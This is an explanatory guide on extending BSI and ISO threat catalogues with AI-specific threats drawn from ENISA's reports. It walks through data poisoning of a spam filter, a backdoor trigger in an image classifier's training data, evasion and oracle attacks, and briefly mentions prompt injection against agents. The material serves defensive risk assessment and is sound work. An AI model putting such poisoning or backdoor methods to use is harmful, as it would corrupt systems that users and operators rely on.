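# Adding AI-specific threats to cyber threat catalogues with ENISA's threat landscape reports

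## What is a threat catalogue, and why do existing ones miss attacks on AI?

A threat catalogue is a maintained list of threats that an organisation selects from when it assesses the risks to its information. Security authorities and standards bodies publish general catalogues, and organisations adapt them to their own systems. The entries range from fire and burst pipes to malware and bribery. These catalogues contain little about how someone might attack an AI system, such as a chatbot, a fraud detector or an assistant that sorts incoming mail.

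An asset is anything of value that needs protection. A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, whether an attack, an accident or a failure. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product or system that a threat can exploit, while a weakness is a general type of flaw that can appear as many different vulnerabilities. Risk combines how often a harm is likely to occur with how much damage it would do.

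Suppose a firm keeps its salary records in a web-based payroll application. The records are the asset, and an outsider reading them is the threat. In version 4.2, the search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a visitor can retrieve the whole table by typing a database command instead of a name. This flaw is the vulnerability, and the vendor can fix it in version 4.3. The weakness is the general mistake of letting input run as a command, which programmers have made in many other products and which no single patch removes. The risk depends on how often outsiders try this attack and how much a leak would cost the firm.

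German sources also distinguish threats from hazards. In a presentation by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which the Cologne group of the country's informatics society (GI Regionalgruppe Köln) has put online, a threat becomes a hazard when it meets an attack surface, and then causes damage. Strictly speaking, BSI's catalogue lists hazards (*Gefährdungen*), but BSI calls them "threats" in English, and the difference matters little for building a catalogue.

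### How an assessor uses the list

IT-Grundschutz, BSI's method for managing information security, dates from 1994. Its risk analysis standard, 200-3, describes step by step how an assessor uses a threat catalogue. The assessor starts from a list of the organisation's business processes, applications, servers and rooms, each with a protection need of normal, high or very high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For ordinary items, such as file servers or firewalls, BSI publishes modules whose requirements address the usual threats. An organisation with normal protection needs can apply these modules without doing its own risk analysis. It must do its own when an item's protection need is higher, when no module fits the item, or when it uses the item in a way the modules do not cover.

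The assessor then marks each threat as directly relevant, indirectly relevant or not relevant to each item. In BSI's example, "Failure of devices or systems" is directly relevant to a server's operating system. Fire needs no separate treatment, because for the operating system it adds nothing beyond the failure of the machine. For every threat that remains, the assessor estimates frequency and damage, uses a matrix to assign a risk category, and decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it with further controls, transfer it (to an insurer, say) or accept it. The assessor then rates the risk again with the new controls taken into account, to see how much they help.

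Before the rating, BSI tells the team to look for additional threats that arise from its particular situation, a step that matters a good deal for AI. It recommends a moderated brainstorm with security officers, administrators, users and perhaps outside experts. In the standard's worked example, the team at a fictional company called RECPLAST identifies tampering by visitors and employees' relatives, who can get into some of the rooms, and damage to equipment on the factory floor. The team finds no additional threats to its database.

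BSI warns that overlooked threats can leave gaps in the resulting security plan. Every later step covers only the threats that the assessor selected, so nobody rates an omitted threat or buys a control against it. The brainstorm is the only chance to catch such a threat, and it depends on somebody in the room already knowing the attack. Everyone knows about burglary, but probably far fewer administrators know how an outsider could corrupt a model through its training data.

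### Two established catalogues

BSI condensed the many specific threats in its modules into 47 elementary threats, numbered G 0.1 to G 0.47. *Elementare Gefährdungen* (2020) explains each one, mostly with examples. The threats include fire, unfavourable climate, water, dust, power cuts, failing suppliers, espionage, theft, software flaws, staff shortages, extortion, malware, denial of service and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). BSI also notes which of the three protection goals each threat directly harms. Fire, for example, is listed only under availability, even though it can also damage data or expose papers during a rescue.

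None of the 47 entries mentions an attack on a machine-learning model, a language model or an agent. The examples are old. The malware entry lists Bugbear and Klez, which spread through email address books in the early 2000s, and the data loss entry describes a PDA falling out of a shirt pocket onto a tiled floor.

The catalogue misses attacks on AI partly because of its age, and partly because BSI wanted a compact list that was always neutral between products and, where possible, between technologies. For the same reason, the payroll hole described above has no entry of its own and falls under software vulnerabilities. But BSI allows for technologies that shape the market so strongly that they affect even the abstract threats, and machine learning is now arguably one of them. BSI also asks organisations that find a new generic threat to report it, so that the catalogue can grow.

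The list is still in use. BSI's *ISO 27001 und IT-Grundschutz* (2023), a table that matches the German method to the international standard ISO 27001, assigns the elementary threats to the risk-assessment step. BSI released the catalogue for a successor, Grundschutz++, on 1 January 2026, and the older version stays valid until the end of 2028 (Puppe, *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*). Certification under the new scheme opens on 1 January 2027 (Puppe, *Grundschutz++*). Certification under the old scheme remains possible until October 2031, according to a timetable in *Grundschutz++*, a set of BSI slides published by the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of German counties.

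Waiting for the successor would be a poor plan for a team that needs threat entries, because the new catalogue lists requirements rather than threats. *Deep-Dive ins neue Kompendium* (Neweling, 2026) describes it as a machine-readable set of requirements, each specifying something an organisation must do, such as log security-relevant events for a set period. Neweling, a consultant who took part in the pilot phases, also complains that the old rulebook lags behind the threats in areas unrelated to AI, such as logging in cloud systems. Version-controlled releases should make updates easier to follow, but they do not supply the missing descriptions of attacks.

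The other widely used reference is ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance on managing information security risks, which is meant for organisations of any type, size or sector (ISO/IEC, 2022). ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the 2022 edition introduced risk scenarios and contrasted two ways of finding risks. In an asset-based search, an organisation goes through what it owns and considers what could happen to each item. A list of threats is most useful for this kind of search. In an event-based search, the organisation starts with a harmful event and works back to how it could come about. The example threats are in Annex A, which ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) marks as informative, meaning that organisations don't have to follow it.

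ISO/IEC published this fourth edition in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so its examples don't include what researchers have since learned about attacks on language models and agents. A team that works from Annex A should search it for the attacks that concern its own AI systems, but shouldn't be reassured if an attack is missing, because the annex is a list of examples and isn't meant to be complete.

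### What changes when a system learns

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. Inference is running the trained model on a new input to get an output. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it produces answers by making such predictions repeatedly. *Angriffe durch KI-Agenten* (Datenschutz PRAXIS, 2026) defines agents as language models that go beyond generating text and use tools on their own.

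The behaviour of such a system therefore depends on its data as much as on its code, which gives attackers a way in that the payroll example did not have. For example, a hypothetical mail provider lets users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and retrains its spam filter on these reports every night. In the simplest version, the filter blocks a web shop's mail if more than half of the reports about it are "spam" reports. A fraudulent shop has 80 "spam" reports and 20 "not spam" reports, so 80 per cent are "spam" and its mail goes to the junk folder. The owner then opens a hundred ordinary accounts, sends one advertisement to each and marks them all "not spam". The share of "spam" reports falls to 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent, and from the next morning the filter delivers the shop's fraudulent mail to everybody.

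Real filters weigh far more evidence than this, but the same principle applies. The code has no flaw, since the filter calculated the share correctly, and the owner broke no access rule, since every customer may open an account and press the button. Yet the system fails at its only purpose. This is called data poisoning.

An assessor who checks the filter against BSI's list will find that software vulnerabilities (G 0.28), intrusion into IT systems (G 0.23) and unauthorised use (G 0.30) do not cover the attack. Two other entries come closer. "Manipulation of information" (G 0.22) includes deliberately recording false data, but BSI says that the more access rights a person has, the worse the manipulation can be. Its example is an employee who secretly uses a colleague's computer to alter the monthly accounts. This would lead the assessor to tighten permissions, which would not have stopped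 the shop owner. "Information or products from an unreliable source" (G 0.20) mentions wrong results and wrong decisions based on false data, but its examples are deceptive emails, press reports, web pages and software updates.

"Replay of messages" (G 0.43) also comes close to covering an attack on agents. Its definition includes specially prepared messages sent to systems or people for the attacker's benefit, which is broad enough for an email that carries hidden instructions to an agent. But the rest of the entry is about recorded passwords and intercepted connections, where the remedy is to authenticate the other party. Authentication alone doesn't prevent the email attack, because an agent can know exactly who sent an email and still carry out the instructions in it.

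So assessors who already know these attacks can file them under an existing heading, but the headings don't alert anyone else to them. A catalogue is mainly meant to point out threats that assessors might otherwise miss.

Existing threat catalogues seem adequate for attackers who use AI as a tool. A phishing email in flawless German is still phishing, and social engineering already has an entry. Some specialists would say that the catalogues miss nothing. *KI verändert die Bedrohungslandschaft, aber nicht die Bedrohung selbst* (2026), an article from Berner Fachhochschule, a Swiss university of applied sciences, reports agreement among experts that AI creates no new categories of threat. In this view, AI leaves the principles and goals of information security unchanged and only lets attackers automate, personalise and scale up what they did before. But the argument doesn't cover attacks on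 AI itself, such as an attack on an AI spam filter. The harm can be described as an ordinary loss of integrity, which is accurate but too general to help an assessor choose a control.

BSI's own procedure lets a team add AI threats without settling whether AI has produced a new category. BSI regards its 47 elementary threats as complete for typical scenarios and discourages teams from looking for more, but it accepts that spelling out a specific aspect of an elementary threat can make it easier to find specific controls. RECPLAST's entry on visitors, for example, does this for the two entries on manipulation. A team can add "false user reports corrupt the spam filter" under G 0.22 in the same way.

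### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The organisation whose publications come closest to filling this gap at European level is ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity. The EU set it up in 2004 and later strengthened it through the Cybersecurity Act. It contributes to EU policy, supports certification schemes for products and services, and works with member states and EU bodies. In its first threat report on AI, ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), the agency distinguished three relations between AI and security:

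- **Cybersecurity for AI** concerns the protection of AI systems themselves, against corrupted data, manipulated models or attacks on the computers they run on.
- **AI to support cybersecurity** means AI as a defender's tool, in email scanning, antivirus software or the analysis of malware.
- **Malicious use of AI** covers AI in the hands of attackers, for example to crack passwords, run fake social media accounts or write more convincing lures.

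These headings give a useful overview of the field, but they make poor categories for a catalogue because they overlap. Under malicious use, ENISA includes both attacks supported by AI and attacks that target existing AI systems to alter what they do. The second kind fits equally well under the first heading. The spam filter is even harder to place because it is both a defender's tool and a target.

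A threat catalogue has to separate attacks on AI from attacks that use AI, because the assessor handles them differently. If the target is a model, its training data or a system built around them, the assessor needs new entries, and must first add the model and the data to the asset list. If that list stops at "mail server", nobody has a reason to ask who can influence the user reports. When an attacker uses AI against a mailbox or a network, the catalogue usually has an entry already, but its rating may be out of date. Datenschutz PRAXIS likewise says that data protection assessments have to change when attacks change. An attack that uses AI against an AI system counts as an attack on AI, because the catalogue sorts entries by target.

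Two German publications already separate the security of AI from the uses of AI. BSI's *Lagebericht 2024* (2024), the office's annual report on the security situation, covers the weaknesses of language models and their misuse in separate sections. The industry association Bitkom's *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025) has one chapter on the security of AI, including attacks on it, and another on how AI can help IT security.

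## What do ENISA's reports on AI security offer a catalogue?

A team can draw on three ENISA reports for entries about AI. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, the 2020 report mentioned above, has the longest list and describes 74 threats to AI systems. It is a thematic threat landscape, meaning a report on the threats to one technology. A 2021 report has a much shorter list, but it connects each threat to the flaws that make it possible and the controls that help against it. In 2023 ENISA added a framework that also covers the organisation and infrastructure around the AI system.

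ENISA lets anyone reproduce the 2020 text if they acknowledge the source, so a team may copy entries into its own catalogue. The team should edit them first, because the list is repetitive and contains a few clear errors.

### How ENISA found its threats

ENISA drew up the 2020 landscape with a working group whose members came from BSI, Airbus, Mastercard, the Italian data protection authority and elsewhere. The method has five steps:

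1. Decide which security properties the system should have.
2. Map the system's components, how they interact and which outside systems they depend on.
3. Pick out the assets that most need protection.
4. Identify threats that would make those assets lose the properties chosen in step 1.
5. Work out, usually from known attacks, whether the system is vulnerable to those threats.

When a fraudulent shop corrupted the spam filter with false user reports, it compromised the integrity of the filter's verdicts. A map of the system shows that user reports are used in the nightly retraining, which makes them an asset. The false reports are the threat, and the filter is vulnerable because anyone can open a hundred accounts.

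For step 4, ENISA considered how assets might fail, individually and in groups. This is the asset-based search that ISO/IEC 27005 describes. This method finds accidents as well as attacks, which is why missing documentation and floods appear in the list next to sabotage. It also produces duplicates, because an attack that passes through three assets can be listed three times.

### Twelve stages and six kinds of asset

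ENISA divides the life of an AI system into twelve stages:

1. **Business goal definition:** the organisation decides what the system is for and how to measure success.
2. **Data ingestion:** data arrive from their sources, continuously or in batches.
3. **Data exploration:** analysts look at what kind of data they have and whether values are missing.
4. **Data pre-processing:** engineers clean and combine the data, convert them to numbers and, where necessary, label them.
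5. **Feature selection:** they keep the parts of the data that matter most to the task and drop the rest.
6. **Model selection or building:** they choose a type of model and a way of training it.
7. **Model training:** the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to the data.
8. **Model tuning:** engineers adjust the settings that training does not learn, called hyper-parameters.
9. **Transfer learning:** the organisation takes a model that somebody else has trained and trains it further.
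10. **Model deployment:** the model goes into service.
11. **Model maintenance:** staff watch for a decline in performance and retrain when needed.
12. **Business understanding:** the organisation assesses what the system is worth to it.

Few systems go through all of these stages separately. ENISA notes that tuning usually overlaps with training and that some projects skip stages. The spam filter repeats ingestion, pre-processing and training every night, so an attacker who misses one chance to feed it false reports gets another the next day.

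The assets fall into six categories. *Data* includes raw, labelled, training, validation and test data. *Model* includes the algorithms, the parameters and the trained model. *Actors* are people and organisations, such as data scientists, data brokers, cloud providers and end users. *Processes* are activities such as collecting and labelling data. *Environment/tools* includes the cloud, software libraries, processors and networks. *Artefacts* range from access control lists and data governance policies to test cases and the business model.

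Annex A defines about 70 assets and gives the stages at which each one matters. It is a good checklist for the asset inventory, since an assessor who has listed only "mail server" can see what is missing. Some distinctions are too fine for most organisations, though, and few need separate lines for "model parameters", "training parameters" and "trained models".

### The eight threat categories

ENISA used the eight categories in its general threat taxonomy for AI rather than creating new ones. The table paraphrases the meaning of each category and gives its number of rows in Annex B, which lists the threats.

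| Category | Meaning | Rows | Example from the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity or abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy a target | 39 | False data in the training set |
| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over other people's communication without consent | 5 | Theft of data in transit |
| Physical attacks | Destroying, altering, stealing or gaining access to physical assets | 5 | Damage to the hardware that hosts a model |
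| Unintentional damage | Accidental harm to people or property that makes something fail or less useful | 19 | Labels deleted by mistake |
| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware or software that works only partly or not at all | 15 | Too little computing power |
| Outages | Unexpected interruptions, or a drop in quality below the required level | 2 | Loss of a communication network |
| Disasters | Sudden accidents or natural catastrophes that cause great damage or loss of life | 2 | Earthquake, flood or fire |
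| Legal | Legal action by third parties to prohibit something or obtain compensation | 9 | Breach of a service agreement |

The inherited categories make it easy to add AI threats to a catalogue that already follows ENISA's scheme. But they sort threats mainly by cause and intention rather than by technique, so nearly all attacks specific to machine learning fall under "nefarious activity".

A team that already has a general threat catalogue can leave out most of the rows on outages, disasters and physical attacks. BSI's list, for example, already includes fire, water and power cuts, and a data centre needs much the same flood precautions whether or not it runs AI. Most of the new material is under nefarious activity, with some under unintentional damage and failures.

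### What an entry looks like

Each row of Annex B has five fields: category, threat, description, potential impact and affected assets. These four paraphrased rows give an idea of the range.

| Category | Threat | Description | Potential impact | Affected assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity | Backdoor attack on training data | An attacker plants a trigger pattern in some of the training data. Showing the model that pattern later produces a chosen error. | Integrity | Data |
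| Nefarious activity | Data poisoning | Someone puts false data into the training or validation set, through legitimate access or by getting past weak access controls. | Integrity, availability | Processes, environment/tools, model |
| Nefarious activity | Model poisoning | An attacker replaces the whole model file with a poisoned one, for instance by exploiting a cloud provider's weaknesses. | Integrity, availability | Model, actors |
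| Unintentional damage | Lack of sufficient representation in data | The data do not reflect the population the system will deal with. A larger sample does not help if the selection is skewed. | Availability | Data |

ENISA illustrates the backdoor with a surveillance camera connected to an image classifier. The attacker adds a picture to the training data that contains a certain pixel pattern and is labelled "policeman". Once the classifier is in use, the attacker walks past the camera carrying a gun and wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern, and no alarm goes off. An example like this is probably more useful to an assessor than the definition, because it shows who needs access to what, and when. Most rows in the annex have no such example.

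The data poisoning row fills the gap in BSI's list shown by the spam filter example, because ENISA's description explicitly includes attackers with legitimate access, such as the shop owner.

But the same row mistakenly omits "data" from the affected assets, listing only processes, tools and the model. A team that filters the annex by "data" in a spreadsheet will not find data poisoning. The backdoor row lists only "data", although the backdoor ends up in the model.

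Other rows need new names. "Elevation-of-Privilege" ordinarily means gaining rights one shouldn't have in an IT system, but under that heading ENISA describes someone exploiting a trained model to learn its parameters or to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. A reader looking for model extraction is unlikely to search there. Related threats appear as "ML model confidentiality" and "Model Disclosure".

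The biggest nuisance is repetition. The annex has 96 rows under 72 different names, two fewer than ENISA's own total of 74, and 21 of those names occur in more than one category. ENISA explains that the same thing can happen by accident or on purpose, which is reasonable, as the remedies may differ. But the impact fields also change between categories, and ENISA doesn't explain why. "Label manipulation or weak labelling" is listed as harming availability and integrity as a malicious act, only availability as an accident, and confidentiality and integrity as a malfunction. It is hard to see why mislabelling would harm confidentiality only when it is a malfunction.

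Threats also overlap within a category. Under nefarious activity, four rows cover inputs that make a model produce wrong outputs: "Adversarial examples", "Misclassification based on adversarial examples", "Transferability of adversarial attacks" and "White-box, targeted or non-targeted". Someone compiling a working catalogue could merge them into one entry on evasion and mention the variants in its description.

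Some rows, such as "Weak encryption" and "Lack of documentation", are weaknesses rather than threats. ENISA concedes that another row, vendor lock-in (dependence on a single supplier), is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

In Annex D, ENISA maps the threats to stages of the AI lifecycle. The annex consists of diagrams, so a team has to copy the stages into its catalogue entries by hand. This is worth doing for the entries it keeps, because the stage often shows who can act on the threat. For example, poisoned training data is a matter for whoever runs data ingestion, while the operations team is more likely to notice odd inputs to a deployed model.

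### Deriving further security properties

In the impact field, ENISA records only confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then derives ten further properties from these three by fixed rules:

| If a threat harms | it may also harm |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Authorisation |
| Integrity and availability | Robustness |
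| Integrity or availability | Safety |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Trustworthiness |
| Any of the three | Transparency, explainability, protection of personal data |

Non-repudiation means nobody can later deny having done something. Robustness is roughly a system's ability to keep performing acceptably in difficult conditions, and explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for an output. ENISA took the properties specific to AI from the work of the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI.

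The row for model poisoning, for example, lists integrity and availability. Under the rules, the threat may therefore harm robustness, safety, authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability, transparency, explainability and the protection of personal data. The rules don't link it to authorisation or trustworthiness, because both also require a loss of confidentiality.

Taken literally, the rules give some strange results. The surveillance camera's backdoor harms only integrity, so the camera would count as no less robust or trustworthy than before, even though it now ignores an armed man wearing the T-shirt that triggers the backdoor. The row on manipulated access control lists describes untrusted sources gaining permissions they should not have. This is clearly a failure of authorisation, but the rules would not count it as one, because ENISA marks only integrity and the rule for authorisation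 requires confidentiality as well. Perhaps ENISA did not mean the "and" in its rules strictly.

The rules also do little to distinguish threats from one another. They treat the loss of any basic property as affecting transparency, explainability and data protection, so every row in the annex lists all three. A team does better to use the ten properties as prompts when writing an entry and to record only those for which it can describe the harm. For the camera, these would certainly include safety and robustness.

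### What the 2020 landscape leaves open

ENISA carried out the first four steps of its method but largely left the fifth, identifying vulnerabilities, to later work. It reasoned that vulnerabilities depend on how a system is used, while the landscape was meant to apply to every sector. An assessor therefore can't determine from the annex whether a given system is vulnerable to a given attack.

The report also gives no likelihoods for the threats, so readers cannot tell from its table whether a flood is more probable than a backdoor in the training data. ENISA describes possible attackers (criminals, insiders, states, terrorists, activists, unskilled imitators and competitors) but says that their order implies no ranking. The report does not list controls either, and ENISA calls in its conclusions for a "toolbox" of measures.

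The scope is narrower than the title suggests. ENISA concentrated on machine learning and dealt only briefly with threats to cloud services, networks and the sensors that supply data, referring readers to its other landscapes for these. In a footnote, it also adopted the working assumption that the data sources are secure. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the row on compromised data brokers, and a team should not carry it over into its own assessment.

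The report's age is the more serious problem. Chatbots appear in it, but as something criminals might hack to steal credit card details. No row covers agents that misuse their tools, or prompt injection, where the attacker only has to get text into a language model's input. The row on adversarial examples is a poor fit for prompt injection because it covers input changes that the human eye can't perceive, and an instruction in plain English is visible.

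### The 2021 report: fewer threats, with flaws and controls

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), published a year later, started from the earlier landscape and supplied much of what it lacked. The agency reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted the same working group. It reduced the threats to six, with seven sub-threats. For each one, it listed what it calls vulnerabilities and assigned controls to them. The table shows one vulnerability and one corresponding control for each of the six threats.

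| Threat | What happens | A flaw that permits it | A control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Small changes to an input cause a large error in the output | No training on manipulated inputs | Add such inputs to the training data |
| Oracle | An attacker sends chosen inputs and learns about the model or its training data from the answers | Outputs that give away too much | Return only the answer, without its probability |
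| Poisoning | An attacker alters the data or the model to change its behaviour | Use of unchecked data | Check the source, format and content of all data |
| Model or data disclosure | Information about the model or its data leaks | Poor management of access rights | Give each role only the access it needs |
| Compromise of components | An attacker gets into a library or tool the application uses | Vulnerable components in the supply chain | Check components before use |
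| Failure or malfunction | The application stops working or works wrongly | Missing documentation | Document the design, the configuration and the intended use |

ENISA's "vulnerabilities", such as "poor access rights management", are mostly weaknesses in the sense introduced earlier. A team that copies these weaknesses into its catalogue should relabel them as such, so that its staff don't look for patches that don't exist.

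This list is a better basis for a catalogue than the 2020 annex. Six threats are few enough for an assessor to consider each one, and the assessor can turn the flaws behind each threat into questions that somebody can answer. For poisoning, the assessor can ask whether the team checks where its data come from and whether it would notice a sudden change in the model's behaviour. The older annex is still useful for variants and details that the short list leaves out, such as the swapped model file.

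ENISA sorts its 37 controls into 11 organisational, 10 technical and 16 specific to machine learning. The first two groups, which make up more than half of the total, are familiar measures such as managing access or including the application in incident response. ENISA included them to make clear that an AI application also needs ordinary security.

One of the specific controls is to enlarge the training data, which dilutes poisoned examples. In the spam filter example, a hundred false reports were enough when the shop had only 100 genuine ones. If 800 out of 1,000 reports were "spam", the same hundred would lower the share only to about 73 per cent (800 out of 1,100), and the filter would still block the shop. The owner would need 600 accounts to reach the 50 per cent at which the mail gets through. ENISA warns that this control is aimed more at poisoning that degrades a model's general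 performance than at backdoors. It also does not help if the additional data come from an unreliable source.

Several other controls have drawbacks that the entry should include. Differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a model can reveal about any individual, can make the model perform much worse. Models that are easy to explain may also be easier to trick. Withholding information about the model offers limited protection, since researchers have often needed very little of it to mount an attack. ENISA says that a determined attacker may get around some controls and that nobody evaluates the AI-specific ones in a standard way. An entry should therefore present them as options that still need testing.

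The two reports also divide the lifecycle differently. The 2021 version has ten stages, including separate ones for cleaning data, testing, evaluation and monitoring, but none for transfer learning or the two business stages. A team has to choose one set before it fills in the field. The 2021 set is more informative about attacks because it lists evasion and oracle attacks only at the monitoring stage, when the model is in use, and poisoning at eight of the ten stages.

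Language models are almost absent here too. ENISA's annex of 40 common algorithms includes GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, but classes it as a supervised method for classification, as if it were designed to sort texts into categories. None of the 13 threats and sub-threats covers instructions hidden in a model's input.

### The 2023 framework: the AI system in its surroundings

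The third report, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), responds to a European Commission request for good practices that go beyond machine learning. Technical standards for the EU's planned AI Act were unlikely to be ready in time, and organisations needed guidance in the meantime. Polemi and Praça, who were both in the 2020 working group, note that the two earlier studies do not fully cover an AI system's life from concept to decommissioning, or its infrastructure and supply chain.

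ENISA's framework has three layers. The bottom layer is ordinary security for the IT that hosts the AI system, including risk management, certification and legal duties. The middle layer covers the assets, threats, controls and tests specific to AI. The top layer adds practices for particular sectors, with sections on energy, health, cars and telecommunications.

The middle layer offers someone writing catalogue entries little new information about attacks. Polemi and Praça keep the eight general categories and repeat five of the six threats from 2021. They omit oracle attacks, possibly because ENISA had already noted in 2021 that these could be treated as a form of disclosure. A catalogue should still list them, because access rights won't stop someone from learning about a model through questions that any customer may ask.

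The framework does add a group of social threats, such as bias, unfairness and decisions that nobody can explain. Following the American standards institute NIST, the authors argue that AI systems are partly social, so threats to them can be social too and can change during the system's life. The 2020 annex already had rows on bias and on profiling users, but the framework gives social threats much more weight. Whether they belong in a security catalogue depends on what the organisation wants to protect. A biased model deserves an entry if the organisation's risk assessment covers harm to customers or applicants. If the assessment covers only the organisation's own information, the entry would probably duplicate the work of whoever handles discrimination and data protection.

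Polemi and Praça also want risk assessments to be dynamic: the organisation should repeat them throughout the system's life and combine them with tools that detect unusual behaviour. This makes sense for a filter that retrains itself every night, since an assessment made in January no longer describes the model in use in June. But they offer no procedure for doing this, and they say that measuring AI threats would first require a widely accepted scale.

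The framework contains one set of figures on how often attacks occur. Polemi and Praça cite a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry, in which 2.1 per cent (about three people) reported evasion attacks and 1.4 per cent (about two) reported poisoning. These numbers are too small to base a rating on, and they leave out any attacks the victims did not notice.

The sector layer provides scenarios. For self-driving cars, it includes five from an earlier study by ENISA and the Commission's research centre: altered street signs or lane markings that deceive the image recognition, interference with the module that plans the car's path, poisoned training data for recognising stop signs, rogue firmware distributed from a manufacturer's hacked servers, and jammed sensors or false satellite positions. Only the first and third depend on how machine learning works. A carmaker's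 catalogue may well include the others already, and its assessors would only need to add the driving model to the affected assets. Two further ENISA reports do the same for medical imaging and for forecasting demand on electricity grids, according to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*.

### Is there a successor?

ENISA does not appear to have replaced the 2020 taxonomy or announced a new edition. Its most recent paper on the subject, published in July (ENISA, 2026), gives the agency's view of cybersecurity in the era of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, rather than an updated threat landscape. *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (CISO Community, 2026) summarises the paper as recommendations for coping with attacks at machine speed, because frontier models shorten the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

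That mainly concerns attacks that use AI. A team can use it to justify raising the ratings of existing entries on software vulnerabilities, but it contains no new descriptions of attacks on models. ENISA intends to refine and expand the recommendations with the member states and align them with a forthcoming Commission action plan, so more may follow. A team that starts now should work from the 2020 and 2021 lists, note in each entry which edition it used, and take its entries on language models and agents from other sources.

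## What do ENISA's annual reports show about real attacks on AI systems?

Recent editions of the ENISA Threat Landscape, the agency's general report on threats to the EU, published every year since 2013, contain little about attacks on AI systems and no figure for how often they happen. They draw on thousands of incidents, but they contain much more about attackers who use AI. ENISA's thematic reports describe what could happen to an AI system, and they give no likelihoods either.

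### How ENISA makes the report

The current version of ENISA's *Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology* dates from August 2025 (ENISA, 2025). Analysts collect incidents every day, mostly from open sources such as security companies' reports, social media, vulnerability disclosures and research. Member states and private partners also contribute information. To decide what to take forward, the analysts give each source a letter for reliability, from A (completely reliable) to F (impossible to judge), and each piece of information a number for credibility, where 1 means that other sources confirm it. They also rate each event's relevance to the EU as high, medium or low, depending on how much it could affect the Union's resilience and the trustworthiness of digital services.

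Next, the analysts convert the material into a common format, sort it by a threat taxonomy and add context, such as the attacker's likely motive. The findings come from expert judgement and structured discussion, so they are assessments rather than statistical estimates.

An attack like the one on the spam filter would probably never get through this process. The mail provider would first have to notice the poisoning, even though it sets off no alarm. The provider would then have to tell somebody, and an analyst would have to find the account of the attack and consider it relevant to the EU, where an attack on one company's spam filter might well score "low".

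Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) note in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* that ransomware and denial-of-service attackers often claim their attacks openly, whereas espionage campaigns take from six months to more than four years to come to light. They also warn that more reports about a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks. Both cautions apply to AI, because a covertly poisoned model would be discovered late, if at all, and stories with "ChatGPT" in the headline spread quickly.

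The method also leaves out accidents, because ENISA defines a cyberattack as an intentional effort to do harm. The annual reports are therefore no use for entries on mislabelled data or missing documentation, which make up a good part of the 2020 list.

### Which categories to follow

The annual reports no longer sort threats into the eight categories of 2020, which group events by kind, such as malicious acts, accidents or outages. ENISA created its general taxonomy in 2016, updated it in 2022 and was revising it again in August 2025. The press release for the latest edition, ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, lists five main categories: cybercrime, state-linked activities, foreign information manipulation and interference, hacktivism (politically motivated hacking) and vulnerabilities. The first four mostly describe who attacks and why, and the fifth covers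 what attackers exploit.

The older scheme works better for a catalogue of threats to AI. Poisoning a spam filter requires the same controls whether the attacker is a fraudulent shop, a foreign intelligence service or an activist, but a catalogue sorted by attacker would have to list it three times. It would also have no place for accidents. A team can still record the newer categories in a separate field for likely attackers, which makes the annual report easier to search. When ENISA publishes its revised taxonomy, the team can update the fields without rewriting the entries.

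### The 2025 edition: AI as tool, lure and target

The 2025 edition covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it stop responding, made up 76.7 per cent of them. Hacktivists carried out most of these attacks, usually with very little effect. Intrusions made up another 17.8 per cent of incidents. Boutemeur and colleagues also break down the data by entry route, sector, objective and type of technology, but none of these breakdowns has a row for AI systems. They discuss AI in a short section of text instead, which covers three quite different things.

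| Role of AI | What attackers did or could do | What it means for the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Write phishing emails, fake voices and faces, develop malware, research targets | Review the ratings of existing entries |
| Lure | Set up fake websites for popular AI products to spread malware | Add an example to the malware or social engineering entry |
| Target | Tamper with models, AI software or the files that AI assistants read | Write new entries where existing ones don't fit |

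Most of the section is about how attackers use AI as a tool. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mainly as research assistants. One North Korean group used AI to generate convincing LinkedIn profiles. Criminals used altered models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT to automate social engineering. Boutemeur and colleagues are more worried about stand-alone malicious systems such as Xanthorox AI, which allegedly runs on its makers' own servers, which would make it harder to detect than a misused commercial service.

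In the section on AI, Boutemeur and colleagues report that over 80 per cent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". Their source is KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training. In the executive summary, they give the figure as a share of all observed social engineering worldwide, which is a much larger claim because social engineering also includes phone calls and fake job offers. A team that uses the figure should apply it only to phishing emails and name KnowBe4 as the source. The figure doesn't measure how many of the emails would have failed without AI.

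Attacks that use AI as a lure need not involve any AI system. Criminals built websites that imitated Kling AI, Luma AI, Canva Dream Lab and DeepSeek to get visitors to install malware. An employee who downloads a fake DeepSeek installer has much the same problem as one who downloads a fake PDF reader, and the same controls help. These cases should not count as attacks on AI.

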